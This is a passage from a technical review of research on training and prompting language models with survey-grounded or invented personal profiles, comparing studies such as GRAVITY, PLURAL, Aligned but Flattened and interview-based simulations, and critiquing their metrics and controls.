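*PLURAL* trains a separate adapter for each country, so it can't show whether one model can learn to follow many different people. *GRAVITY* (Dey, Rosa and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that can in principle do so. The model receives a user's profile as part of its input and rewrites a book's description to appeal to that user. The main experiment covered 400 Amazon customers, 100 each from the United States, Brazil, Japan and India, who had each rated at least 50 books.

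The profiles include GPT-4o's guesses about how each customer would respond to 150 statements about values, such as "Leisure time is important in life". Dey and colleagues based 130 of the statements on the World Values Survey and the rest on two theories of culture and values. The customers never responded to the statements themselves. GPT-4o read each customer's reviews and demographics and decided whether the person would support each statement, oppose it or be neutral. Another model inferred the customer's personality from the same reviews. The profiles are therefore closer to the guessed-answer control than to survey-grounded profiles.

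To create training data, GPT-4o wrote three pairs of short scenes for each statement. In one scene, Maria closes her laptop and joins her friends for a walk in the park, and in the other, John works late and calls leisure a waste of time. Maria's scene became the preferred text for customers GPT-4o had judged to support the statement about leisure, and John's for those it had judged to oppose it. Dey and colleagues left out any statement on which GPT-4o had judged the customer neutral. They added pairs about personality and favourite genres, which brought the total to about 1,000 pairs per customer, and trained a single Llama model on all customers' pairs with DPO.

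This design would make a shuffled-answer control easy, because the scenes about values come from one shared pool and only the labels depend on the customer. Researchers could swap two customers' labels without changing the scenes. Dey and colleagues did not run this control. They compared the model with seven other methods, including one that also used DPO but trained on "naive" synthetic pairs, for which GPT-4o had seen only the customer's age, gender and country.

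GPT-4o then played each customer and ranked the descriptions. It put *GRAVITY*'s first in 26.75% of cases and the naive method's first in 22.25%, a difference of about 90 first places across 2,000 descriptions from each method. *GRAVITY*'s descriptions beat the original 82.5% of the time, compared with 79.0% for the naive method's. On a five-point scale of how interesting the descriptions were, the two methods scored almost the same, at 4.03 and 4.02.

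The advantage over the original description also varied from country to country:

| Customers | *GRAVITY* preferred to original | Naive pairs preferred to original |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80.75% | 79.5% |
| Brazil | 78.5% | 81.25% |
| Japan | 86.25% | 74.5% |
| India | 83.75% | 74.25% |

Nearly all of the gain came from Japan and India, and in Brazil the naive pairs did better. Perhaps richer profiles help most where a model's default responses suit the audience least, but two countries are too few to establish that.

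Several other differences between the methods could explain the result. The naive method had as few as 100 pairs for some customers, about a tenth as many as *GRAVITY*. Its pairs also contrasted an engaging description with one that GPT-4o had made less engaging, which teaches a model to avoid dull writing more than to suit a particular reader. For the final descriptions, *GRAVITY*'s prompt included the customer's values and personality, while the naive method's prompt contained only demographics. Part of the gain may have come from the prompt rather than the training.

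GPT-4o was not an independent judge either, because it ranked the descriptions after reading a summary of the same reviews from which it had inferred the customer's values. If it wrongly inferred from someone's taste in novels that they valued adventure, it could have introduced that mistake into the training data and then ranked descriptions higher for reflecting it.

The training method mattered about as much as the profiles did. The profile-based data had an advantage only with DPO. When Dey and colleagues used the same data for SFT, their model came first in 20.25% of cases, slightly behind the naive method's 20.75%.

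Dey and colleagues also removed one kind of data at a time. The share of descriptions that the judge preferred to the original fell by 8.92 points without the pairs about values, 10.34 without those about interests, and 8.48 without those about personality. These losses suggest that each kind of data contributed, but removing one also left the model with fewer pairs, and a model trained on randomly assigned values might have kept much of the benefit. It is also puzzling that the drops start from 86.73%, which Dey and colleagues report as the result for their human participants, when the judge's figure in the main comparison is 82.5%.

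The study's only direct evidence from real people comes from 30 participants in each of the four countries. Dey and colleagues asked them to respond to ten statements about values, then used GPT-4o to predict their other responses, so these profiles were partly grounded in real answers. When participants saw five of the predictions about themselves, they accepted 84% on average. This is encouraging for building profiles from short questionnaires, although people may be inclined to agree with plausible statements about themselves.

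Each participant then ranked three descriptions for each of ten books. They ranked *GRAVITY*'s first 61.3% of the time, compared with 30.9% for a method that rewrites the description in several prompted steps and 7.8% for the original. But they never saw descriptions from the model trained on naive pairs, so their rankings can't show whether better profiles made the training more effective.

### Experiments that come close

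No other published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to train the same model on matched amounts of survey-grounded and invented data. Several make similar comparisons, but not all of them found that survey-grounded data worked better.

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared training on World Values Survey answers alone with training on the same answers plus texts about each culture from Wikipedia and NormAd, a collection of everyday social situations. Training on the answers alone could make different cultures' norms more alike and interfere with the model's factual knowledge. Adding the texts made the cultures more distinct, though the effect on other tasks varied. *PLURAL*'s pipeline partly responds to this work by turning survey answers into situations before training. Its adapter for Brazil showed no loss on a standard test of general knowledge.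 But if much of the benefit comes from situations and stories, a good share of *PLURAL*'s gain could come from the stage that writes them, which can also be used with invented profiles.

Training on purely invented data can also help. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) reports that several models aligned better with cultural values after training on conversations in which language models played people from a given culture in generated social situations. This is consistent with the PersonaHub result, in which invented Indian personas seemed to help a little. An untrained model is therefore too weak a baseline for judging survey data.

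Other researchers have compared real and invented profiles without training a model on either. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) reports that profiles drawn from real social media, then selected to match a population, outperformed widely used persona collections on seven simulation tasks. This result doesn't show what real sources or careful selection would achieve alone. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) builds profiles from real users' behaviour to predict how people will respond to different versions of a product. It concludes from earlier work on role-playing that profiles from another domain rarely do better than basic demographics unless they closely match the people of interest. A values survey closely matches GLOBE's dilemmas about bonuses and promotions, but may be a poor match for much of what people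 ask a chatbot.

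## Do models trained on survey answers keep different groups apart?

*PLURAL*'s adapters brought a model closer to the published profiles of five countries. But a separate adapter for each country is only useful if switching from India's to Japan's, for example, changes the replies in the right way. In the studies that measured this, models trained on survey answers differed much less from one country to the next than people do, even when the models' average error fell.

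### How the error can fall without any steering

Suppose two countries score 5.5 and 4.5 on a cultural dimension that runs from 1 to 7, and an untrained model gives both a 3. Training could change the model in several ways.

| | Country A | Country B | Average error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 5.5 | 4.5 | – | 1.0 |
| Untrained model | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Identical adapters | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
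| Nearly identical adapters | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Distinct adapters | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Identical adapters halve the error even though the model can't tell the two countries apart. The distinct adapters reproduce the whole gap between the countries and don't reduce the error at all. If *a* and *b* are the adapters' scores and both are below their targets, the average error is

$$\frac{(5.5 - a) + (4.5 - b)}{2} = \frac{10 - (a + b)}{2}$$

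The error depends only on the sum of the two adapters' scores, so raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 widens the gap between them by 0.2 without changing the error. A developer who wants to know whether adapters steer a model therefore has to measure the gap directly.

### How much variation *PLURAL*'s adapters kept

In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues compared the GLOBE profiles of every pair of countries and averaged the differences, then did the same for the adapted models. The average difference was 0.494 points between countries and 0.089 between models, so about 18% of the variation remained after training.

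Even some of that 18% could be due to chance, because two adapters trained on different samples of Indians would also differ a little. Agarwal and colleagues don't report by how much.

The spread also helps show how much of India's improvement depended on Indian answers, which the comparison with PersonaHub left open. Training on all the Indian pairs reduced the error from 1.304 to 0.943. Another country's adapter typically differs from India's by about 0.089, so its error for India would typically be at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032. That adapter would achieve at least three-quarters of India's improvement without training on any Indian answers.

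India's adapter might be less typical than this assumes. But the average difference across the ten pairs is 0.089, so no two adapters can differ by more than about 0.22. If they did, each of the other three would also have to be far from at least one of them, which would raise the average. Even with a difference of 0.22, the other adapter would provide more than a third of the improvement.

The adapters may still differ in the right directions. In Agarwal and colleagues' two-dimensional plot of the profiles, the adapted models formed a tight cluster but seemed to have moved towards their own countries. A table of every adapter's error for every country would test this better and need no further training.

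### Is the data or the training at fault?

Agarwal and colleagues mainly blame the training method. Their generated replies still contained enough information for a classifier to identify a respondent's country 78% of the time, so the differences had not disappeared before training began. They also trained new adapters on the same data with SFT:

| Training method | Passes through the data | Variation kept |
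|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 18% |
| SFT | 1 | 23% |
| SFT | 2 | 30% |

This shows that the data can support more variation than DPO preserved, but it is weaker evidence that DPO is the main problem. The methods differ by only five percentage points after one pass each, and a second pass of SFT added seven more. Agarwal and colleagues did not try a second pass of DPO, which might have helped as much. They also don't report how close the SFT models came to each country's profile, and more variation is only useful if it brings the models closer to those profiles.

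DPO may compress differences because its training signal fades once the model favours the preferred reply clearly more than the reference model does. All five adapters start from the same reference model, so they may stop changing before they differ much. SFT makes no comparison with a reference model and keeps training the model to reproduce the preferred replies.

The data could still account for much of the loss. A classifier can identify a country from small but consistent differences, so 78% accuracy doesn't mean the differences are large. If most people in all five countries say family is very important, most of the pairs about family will train every adapter toward the same answer. The adapters would then be alike because they reflect the survey faithfully.

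Some of the base model's values may also be hard to change, which would limit how far adapters for different groups can separate on them. Scores on gender egalitarianism hardly moved on average. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that earlier safety training may explain this, since matching some countries would require a model to endorse unequal rights to work.

The target may also be impossible to reach. If the language model that scored the replies used a narrower part of the scale than GLOBE's managers did, even perfectly trained adapters would seem too similar.

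### Ten cultures and ten adapters

Adilazuarda and colleagues found a similar lack of separation in *From Surveys to Narratives*, using a different test. They trained an adapter for each of ten combinations of language and culture: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, German, Greek, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. The training data were World Values Survey questions and answers. Following an earlier method, they represented each culture by its average opinion, so the data did not describe individual respondents.

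The adapted models then judged 68,607 texts from 59 datasets, mostly deciding whether a text was offensive, hateful or abusive. The idea was that an adapter that had learned a culture's values should judge that culture's texts better than the other adapters. But people's survey answers about whether children suffer when their mother works may reveal little about which insults they find offensive, and a few of the datasets covered spam detection.

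Adilazuarda and colleagues summarised the results with a measure called C-DIST, for cultural distinctiveness. It uses F1 scores, which combine how many offensive texts a model catches with how often it is right when it calls a text offensive. If *M<sub>i,j</sub>* is the F1 score of culture *i*'s adapter on culture *j*'s texts, then for *n* cultures

$$\text{C-DIST} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

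Each adapter's score on its own culture's texts is divided by the best score that any adapter achieved on them. Suppose there were only two cultures, with these F1 scores:

| | Korean texts | Spanish texts |
|---|---|---|
| Korean adapter | 40 | 45 |
| Spanish adapter | 50 | 60 |

The Korean adapter gets 40/50 = 0.8 and the Spanish adapter gets 60/60 = 1, so C-DIST is 0.9, which sounds high even though the Spanish adapter is better at judging both sets of texts. More seriously, if the Korean adapter were an exact copy of the Spanish one, both would match the best score and C-DIST would be a perfect 1.0. A high score therefore doesn't show that the adapters are specialised, though a low score would rule it out.

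After training on survey answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that *PLURAL* also used, had a C-DIST of 0.76. The Spanish adapter scored best on eight of the ten sets of texts. The Arabic adapter came ninth out of ten on Arabic texts, with less than half the Spanish adapter's score.

Matching the adapter to the culture of the texts made very little difference. In the full table of results, adapters averaged 76% of the best score on their own culture's texts and 72% on another culture's.

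On this task, a single adapter trained on all ten cultures' survey answers did better than ten adapters each trained on one culture's answers. Its average F1 score was 34.6. The separate adapters averaged 28.0 on their own cultures' texts, below the untrained model's 30.0.

### Do stories help?

Adilazuarda and colleagues suspected that survey answers alone give a model too little context, so they added Wikipedia articles and scenes from NormAd, such as one in which a guest texts a friend before visiting and asks when she should leave. They conclude that such narratives consistently make cultures more distinct than survey data alone, but their C-DIST scores are less consistent than that:

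| Training data | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey answers and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey answers and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adding NormAd raised the score for all three models, though by only 0.02 for Gemma and Qwen. Adding Wikipedia helped only Llama. With all three sources, Llama scored the same as with survey answers alone, and Gemma and Qwen scored lower. Adding both kinds of narrative therefore cancelled the gain from NormAd, which suggests that narratives in general are not what the survey answers lack.

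Even Llama's large gain from NormAd came only partly from its adapters becoming more distinct. Its matched adapters improved from 76% to 89% of the best score, but its mismatched adapters also improved, from 72% to about 81%. The advantage of using the right adapter grew from about four percentage points to eight, and the rest of the rise in C-DIST came from adapters performing more similarly overall. The Chinese and Spanish adapters were each the best on their own texts when trained on survey answers alone, but only the Spanish one was after NormAd was added.

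Qwen's high C-DIST scores are also ambiguous. Training on survey answers barely changed its average F1 score (49.1 to 48.5). Ten adapters that hardly alter a model will perform much alike, so they will score high on C-DIST.

The models also often gave invalid answers, such as repeating or continuing the text instead of choosing an option. The untrained Llama did this 21.2% of the time, which fell to 10.8% after training on survey answers and 8.9% with NormAd. Adilazuarda and colleagues describe a procedure that records a default answer when it can't find a valid one, so an adapter can improve its score just by learning to answer in the expected format. They acknowledge that training on survey answers may have made the model better at following instructions without improving its understanding of cultural values.

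This could explain why the Spanish adapter did best on nearly everyone's texts. If it happened to learn the format most reliably, it would have an advantage in every language. Adilazuarda and colleagues report invalid replies for each kind of training but not for each adapter, so readers can't check this. Gemma showed the opposite pattern, with no invalid replies after training on survey answers alone and 5.9% after training that included NormAd. Those invalid replies may have hidden some of the benefit of the stories.

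### One model that knows who is asking

The country adapters in these two studies never received a profile, so they may have had too little information to tell people apart. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) gave models a profile of each respondent (country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status) and asked the models to answer World Values Survey questions as that person. They trained six models with SFT on the real answers of 20 respondents from each of 14 countries, then tested the models on 31 questions with 80 other people from each country.

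Their measure of similarity gives partial credit for near misses. If two answers on a scale with *k* options are *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub>, it is

$$S = 1 - \frac{|y_1 - y_2|}{k - 1}$$

For questions without an ordered scale, the similarity *S* is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. *Alignment* is the average *S* between a model's answer and the real person's. *Diversity* is the average of 1 − *S* between a model's answers for people from different countries. Both averages are multiplied by 100.

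Training raised alignment for every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points. Diversity fell sharply. Among real people it was 37.9, and among the untrained models it ranged from 17.5 to 31.2:

| Model | Diversity before training | Diversity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 17.5 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 | 21.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24.5 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 31.2 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 21.3 | 10.0 |
| Mistral | 26.9 | 5.7 |

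Zhang and colleagues also trained versions without American and Australian respondents, in case those two countries dominated the data. Diversity stayed below 11 for every model, and for Gemma it fell to 0.5.

The human figure of 37.9 is too high a target for a model that gives its best guess for each person. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 55% in another answer yes to a question. Two people picked at random, one from each country, will disagree 49% of the time. A model that has learned both percentages exactly and always gives the likelier answer will say yes for everyone, so its diversity will be zero. A model can therefore lose diversity even as it learns more about how each group answers. Zhang and colleagues caution that higher diversity is not necessarily more realistic, and an untrained model's answers may be varied but wrong.

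However, best guesses should still vary between countries as different as Nigeria and China, and the trained models mostly gave everyone the same answer. Real people used an average of 3.6 different options per question and the untrained models used between 2.1 and 2.7, but four of the six trained models used fewer than 1.5. The trained models' usual answer wasn't always the most popular one among real people either. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of real people said "trust somewhat", but nearly all of the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time.

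Training raised average alignment but lowered it for some people. For one Nigerian profile, alignment fell in every model family, and in a Qwen model it dropped from 51.5 to 37.6.

The amount of training may be part of the reason. Each model was trained on only 280 respondents, with one pass through their answers. A model can quickly reduce its error by learning which answer is most popular overall, but it may need much more training to learn who answers differently. Agarwal and colleagues found a wider spread after a second pass of SFT, which fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the collapse happens because training confines cultural information to a narrow set of the model's internal units. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the units that were most active before training were still among the most active afterwards. They present this as an interpretation and did not test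 whether this narrowing causes the collapse.

### Training only where people agree

In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to make the differences between groups easier to learn by removing disagreement within each group. They also used real World Values Survey answers, to 16 questions in ten countries, and described each respondent by 11 traits, including religion, occupation and income. They discarded answers to a question when people with identical traits answered it differently. This left 56,152 training examples.

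The filter had a limited effect because only about 32.8% of the examples came from people who shared all 11 traits with someone else. The other two-thirds came from respondents who were each the only member of their group, so there were no other answers to compare theirs with. These respondents would pass the filter even if their opinions were unusual.

Zhu and colleagues trained their models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which a model attempts the same question several times and training reinforces the attempts that earn more than the average reward for that question. Attempts earned a reward for choosing the respondent's actual answer and a further reward for using the right format. Before answering, the model had to reason step by step about how the person's traits might affect their values.

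The trained Qwen3-8B gave the right answer 48.6% of the time for combinations of traits that it had not seen in training. GPT-4o, without this training, was right 48.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-v3.2 was right 45.1% of the time. Training raised the smaller Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 44.3% to 47.9%. Zhu and colleagues had filtered out contested cases, where similar people disagree. When they kept these cases and used the majority answer, the model's accuracy was 46.5%, so the filter added 1.4 points. However, they also drew the test questions from the filtered data, so the test left out the contested cases.

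The models in *DVMap* appear to preserve more variety than those in *Aligned but Flattened*. In the main comparison, the trained 8B model's overall distribution of answers was the closest to people's. But the main tests did not measure differences between groups, and a model can match the overall distribution while giving the wrong answers for particular groups. On questions about values that the models had not seen in training, the 4B and 8B models became more accurate, but their distributions became slightly less realistic. Accuracy was also lowest on the most contested questions, where steering matters most.

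Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing steering when they switched a person's income between high and low and kept the other ten traits the same. Across 5,446 pairs of examples, the trained models changed their answers about subjects such as religion and trust less often than the untrained ones did. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models had learned not to overreact to income, but models that were becoming less responsive to profiles in general would produce the same result. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often real people who differ in income but are otherwise alike give different answers.

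### Do the differences form the right pattern?

Even a model that keeps groups far apart can get their differences wrong. For example, it might make more religious countries less trusting when they are actually more trusting. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of mistake using 193 World Values Survey questions and ten groups, including Germans, Latin Americans, women and conservatives.

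They calculated each group's average answer to each question. For every pair of questions, they checked whether the groups that scored high on one also tended to score high on the other. With 193 questions, this gives 18,528 correlations. They did the same with a model's answers and compared the two sets of correlations.

The trained model in this study was OpinionGPT, an existing set of adapters that were trained on Reddit posts, not survey answers. The posts came from forums such as r/AskAGerman, where members of a particular group answer questions. Williams and colleagues compared OpinionGPT with Phi-3, a small model they prompted to answer as a member of each group. Each version answered every question 500 times.

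OpinionGPT came closer than the prompted model to the groups' actual distributions of answers, but it was marginally worse at reproducing the correlations between answers. Neither model came close to the correlations in the human answers. A developer who compared the models only on individual questions would have chosen OpinionGPT without seeing that it was slightly worse on correlations.

The test is limited because each correlation depends on only ten groups, and several of them overlap. For example, a German woman may also be a conservative. The test also uses only group averages, so it doesn't measure how opinions combine within individuals.

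Correlations can't replace a measure of spread either. If three groups actually score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on a question and a model gives them 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, the question's correlations with other questions will be the same as if the model had reproduced the full differences. A set of adapters that kept exactly 18% of every difference between countries would therefore reproduce the correlations perfectly, yet a user who switched between them might hardly notice a change.

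## What tells most about a person: demographics, survey answers, interviews or past choices?

A model can treat two people differently only if their profiles differ in a way that is relevant to the question. If profiles contain only age, sex and country, a devout grandmother and a woman of the same age next door who never goes to church have identical profiles, and training cannot help a model tell them apart. Researchers have compared how much demographics, survey answers, interviews and past choices reveal about a person, mostly by having a language model use them to predict the person's other answers.

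### Measuring the information in a profile

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, devised a measure that works for any description of a person. In their datasets, many people judged, for example, whether a comment was hateful. They trained several versions of a small language model, Gemma 2, to predict each person's ratings. One version was given only the comment. Others were also given the rater's demographics, some of the rater's other ratings, or a *value profile*, a description of the rater's values that a second language model wrote from those ratings.

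They tested each version on people who were not in the training data. A model's loss on a rating is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the person's actual choice, so the loss is small when the model is confident and right. The information in a type of description *D* is the amount by which it lowers the average loss:

$$I(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[-\log p_{\emptyset}(y_i \mid x_i)\Big] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[-\log p_{D}(y_i \mid x_i, D_i)\Big]$$

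Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the item, *y<sub>i</sub>* the rating and *D<sub>i</sub>* the description of the rater. The model *p*<sub>∅</sub> was trained without descriptions, and *p<sub>D</sub>* was trained with them.

Suppose that without a description of a woman, a model gives her actual rating a probability of 0.5. With her value profile the probability rises to 0.8, and with her past ratings it rises to 0.9. The three losses are 0.693, 0.223 and 0.105, so the value profile lowers the loss by 0.470 and the past ratings lower it by 0.588. The profile therefore keeps 80% of the information in the ratings.

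In the experiments, past ratings were generally the most informative, followed by value profiles and then demographics. On the four largest collections, the best value profiles kept more than 70% of the information in the past ratings, though that information may itself be modest. One of the four collections has no individual raters, so Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty in it as a person.

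Demographics usually added little, except on OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion polls, where they were more informative than the value profiles. Sorensen and colleagues attribute this to political affiliation, which predicts answers to political questions well. The most informative description was generally a value profile combined with demographics, which favours survey-grounded profiles that contain both.

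However, the ranking doesn't show how survey answers compare with past ratings, because a model inferred the value profiles from earlier ratings and nobody asked the raters about their values. Past ratings also had an advantage, since a person's earlier judgements of hateful comments closely resemble the judgements that the model had to predict.

### How many survey answers does a model need?

*The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (Li, Peris and colleagues, 2023) describes people only by their patterns of opinion. It applies collaborative filtering, a technique from recommender systems, to the answers of 18,339 Americans in OpinionQA. The technique represents each person and each question as a list of 16 numbers, chosen so that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results approximates the person's answer. People who answer alike get similar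 lists, whatever their age or party.

A small trained network then converted a person's list into an input that a language model could use, while the language model itself stayed fixed. Li and colleagues report that this improved accuracy by 57% to 77% over the best alternative for each model. But the alternatives were prompts without any training, so the comparison mixes the effect of better information with the effect of training. They also ran their trained system with group averages in place of individual opinions, which helps to separate the two. These are the results for GPT-J, the most accurate of their four models:

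| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question only | 26.5% |
| 13 demographic traits, in a prompt | 31.9% |
| Five of the person's other answers, in a prompt | 39.3% |
| Average opinions of the person's party, with training | 55.6% |
| Average opinions of one of six like-minded groups, with training | 55.8% |
| The person's own opinions, with training | 61.8% |

Most of the improvement came before the model was given each person's own opinions. Using those opinions instead of the party average added about 6 percentage points for GPT-J and 5 to 8 across the four models. Sorting people into six groups by opinion worked barely better than sorting them by party.

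The system also needed many answers from each new person. For people outside the training data, GPT-J correctly predicted 41.4% of a person's other answers from one answer, 49.3% from five, 55.1% from 20 and 58.8% from 100. So it took roughly 20 answers to match the party average, although Li and colleagues tested the party averages on different people. A *PLURAL* profile has a single group of answers, which is enough to write a scene about the same subject but may reveal little about the respondent's views on other subjects.

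A few answers can be more useful when the goal is to predict a country's average. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) built each respondent's profile from only ten World Values Survey items. These items underlie the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places societies on one scale from traditional to secular values and another from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. A language model turned each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". Abels and colleagues gave these profiles to 12 models, then averaged the models' predictions for 35 other questions in ten societies, including Ghana, Japan and the United Kingdom.

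For most combinations of model and country, these value profiles had lower error than prompts that asked for the answer of a typical human, a typical person from the country or a person with certain demographic traits. They helped most in places that are poorly represented in training data, such as Ghana. Adding the respondent's nationality made a large difference to demographic profiles but only a modest one to value profiles, which suggests that the ten answers already contained much of what a model infers from a country's name.

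Giving the models raw survey answers as examples also worked much worse than describing the same answers in sentences. Sorensen and colleagues found past ratings more informative than value profiles, but they had trained a model to use each kind of description. A model without that training may need the answers described in sentences.

Sentences also worked better when they discouraged unwarranted conclusions. For example, a sentence about opposing homosexuality could make clear that the person is not necessarily conservative in other ways. This is an easy way to make models less likely to give a simulated person views that all fit one ideology.

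Even so, the simulated answers varied much less than real ones. Developers often try to fix this by raising the temperature, but on an ordered scale that also moves the average. Suppose a model gives the options 1 to 4 probabilities of 0.01, 0.04, 0.25 and 0.70, for an average of 3.64. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the average to 3.27. Abels and colleagues added a term that corrects this:

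$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T} \exp(\beta r_k)$$

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the original probability of option *k*, *r<sub>k</sub>* is its position on the scale and *T* is the temperature. They choose β so that the average returns to its original value, 3.64 in this example. The spread of the calibrated answers was much closer to that of real answers, and the averages were no less accurate. But the correction adjusts each profile's answer separately and keeps its average unchanged, so it makes each simulated person less certain without making the simulated people differ more from one another.

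### When real data comes from the wrong place

Abels and colleagues took their profiles and test questions from the same survey. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write profiles from real people's film reviews, shopping histories or answers to a survey other than the one being predicted. Claude then used 30 profiles at a time to predict how a demographic group, such as men or Democrats, had answered one of five surveys.

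The table gives the average error for two of these surveys, one of which is the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running study of American attitudes. An error of 15% means that 15% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the group's real answers.

| Information about each simulated person | GSS | OpinionQA, wave 29 |
|---|---|---|
| One demographic trait, such as "male" | 15.1% | 13.0% |
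| Profile invented by Claude | 16.0% | 15.7% |
| Profile from shopping history | 16.3% | 16.0% |
| Profile from film reviews | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Profile from another survey | 16.7–19.2% | 14.9–17.2% |

On three of the five surveys, no profile did better than the best simple prompt. On the other two, the clearest improvement came from the invented profiles, which had an error of 19.1% on one survey, compared with 20.4% for the best simple prompt. Using real data was therefore not enough by itself to give profiles a reliable advantage over invented ones.

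Part of the problem was that Claude had to guess the demographics of the people behind the data and sometimes put a woman's profile among the men. When Lee and colleagues assigned the profiles using people's true demographics, the error fell in every case they tested. For instance, the error on the GSS with profiles from OpinionQA's wave 29 fell from 18.4% to 15.9%. That was still slightly worse than naming one trait.

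Profiles did beat the single trait when they came from the same survey as the test questions, included true demographics and drew on at least 40% of the survey's questions. Lee and colleagues ran the experiment three times with 80% of the questions, and the profiles reduced the error from 13.1% to 11.1%, from 14.7% to 13.9% and from 16.9% to 15.3%. These gains are consistent but small, given that each profile used most of a long survey. The test also covered only groups, so it could have missed gains in predicting individuals.

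These results make a developer's choice of survey as important as the decision to use one. A values survey may be a good source for advice about family and religion but no better than an invented character for advice about software.

### What a two-hour interview adds

An interview lets people explain what matters to them instead of choosing from a list. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared interviews with surveys for the same people. The researchers first released the study as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and later repeated its simulations with a much newer model.

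Park and colleagues used an AI voice interviewer to question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects ranging from childhood to money and politics. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (GSS), a personality test and several experiments, and repeated them two weeks later. A language model predicted each person's GSS answers from some of this information. When the information included survey answers, the researchers removed the questions that the model had to predict.

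| Information about the person | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |

People gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time, so no model could be expected to do much better. Always choosing the sample's most common answer to a question would have been right 59.3% of the time. Demographics alone therefore gave Claude almost no useful information about individuals.

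The newer model was about 4 points more accurate whatever information it was given, but with both models, survey answers gave about 9 points more accuracy than demographics. At least in this comparison, using a better model did not make up for having less information about the person.

Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief about the original study, reports that the simulations reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Always choosing the most common answer would score about 75% on the same scale (59.3 divided by 79.5), so the 85% figure is less impressive than it sounds.

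Interviews and surveys were almost equally informative overall, but interviews were better for predicting people's work, background, religion and well-being, while survey answers were better for predicting attitudes. Most of an interview's benefit remained when a random 80% of the transcript was removed, with Claude still right 67.1% of the time. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, whereas the World Values Survey's answers already exist.

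Including people's real answers in the profiles also made the simulated attitudes less closely tied to ideology. The average correlation between the two was 0.57 with demographics alone and 0.38 with interviews and survey answers, compared with 0.26 among the participants. Even profiles with only demographics produced almost none of the leftward drift that appears when models write more of each profile.

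Park and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the GSS questions. Given interviews and survey answers, it was right 75.2% of the time, up from 69.0% before training. Given only demographics, it was right 62.2% of the time after the same training, 13 points less than with interviews and survey answers. This may partly explain why the models in *Aligned but Flattened* gave people in different countries such similar answers, since the profiles contained only demographics. The trained Qwen had seen how other people answered the test questions, an advantage a chatbot wouldn't have with a new question.

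Several members of the team have founded or hold shares in companies that simulate human behaviour. They collected the data and ran the first analyses before founding the companies, but revised the study afterwards.

A *digital twin* is a similar simulation of one real person, usually built from questionnaires. The best-known public dataset, *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia and colleagues, 2025), contains 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions. The questions were split into four rounds and took each person 2.42 hours in total, on average. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built from this dataset predict about 72% of people's answers correctly, which is 88% of the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Claude also scored 88% by this measure with either interviews or survey answers, though on different questions.

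A follow-up, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), gave each digital twin a real person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twin with that person on new tasks. It describes five distortions, and Park and colleagues later tested their own simulations for several of them. One test checked whether each simulation resembled its own person more than a generic simulation given no personal information. With demographics alone, Claude's answers matched the generic simulation 75% of the time and the real person 61%. With interviews and survey answers, they matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the real person 73%.

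Another test checked whether simulations agreed more often with the person or with a demographic stereotype. Simulations based on short self-descriptions agreed more often with the stereotype, by 15.6 points. Those based on a two-hour interview and a long survey agreed more often with the person, but by only 3.6 points, so even a detailed profile can leave a simulation close to the stereotype.

### Predicting an answer or predicting a choice

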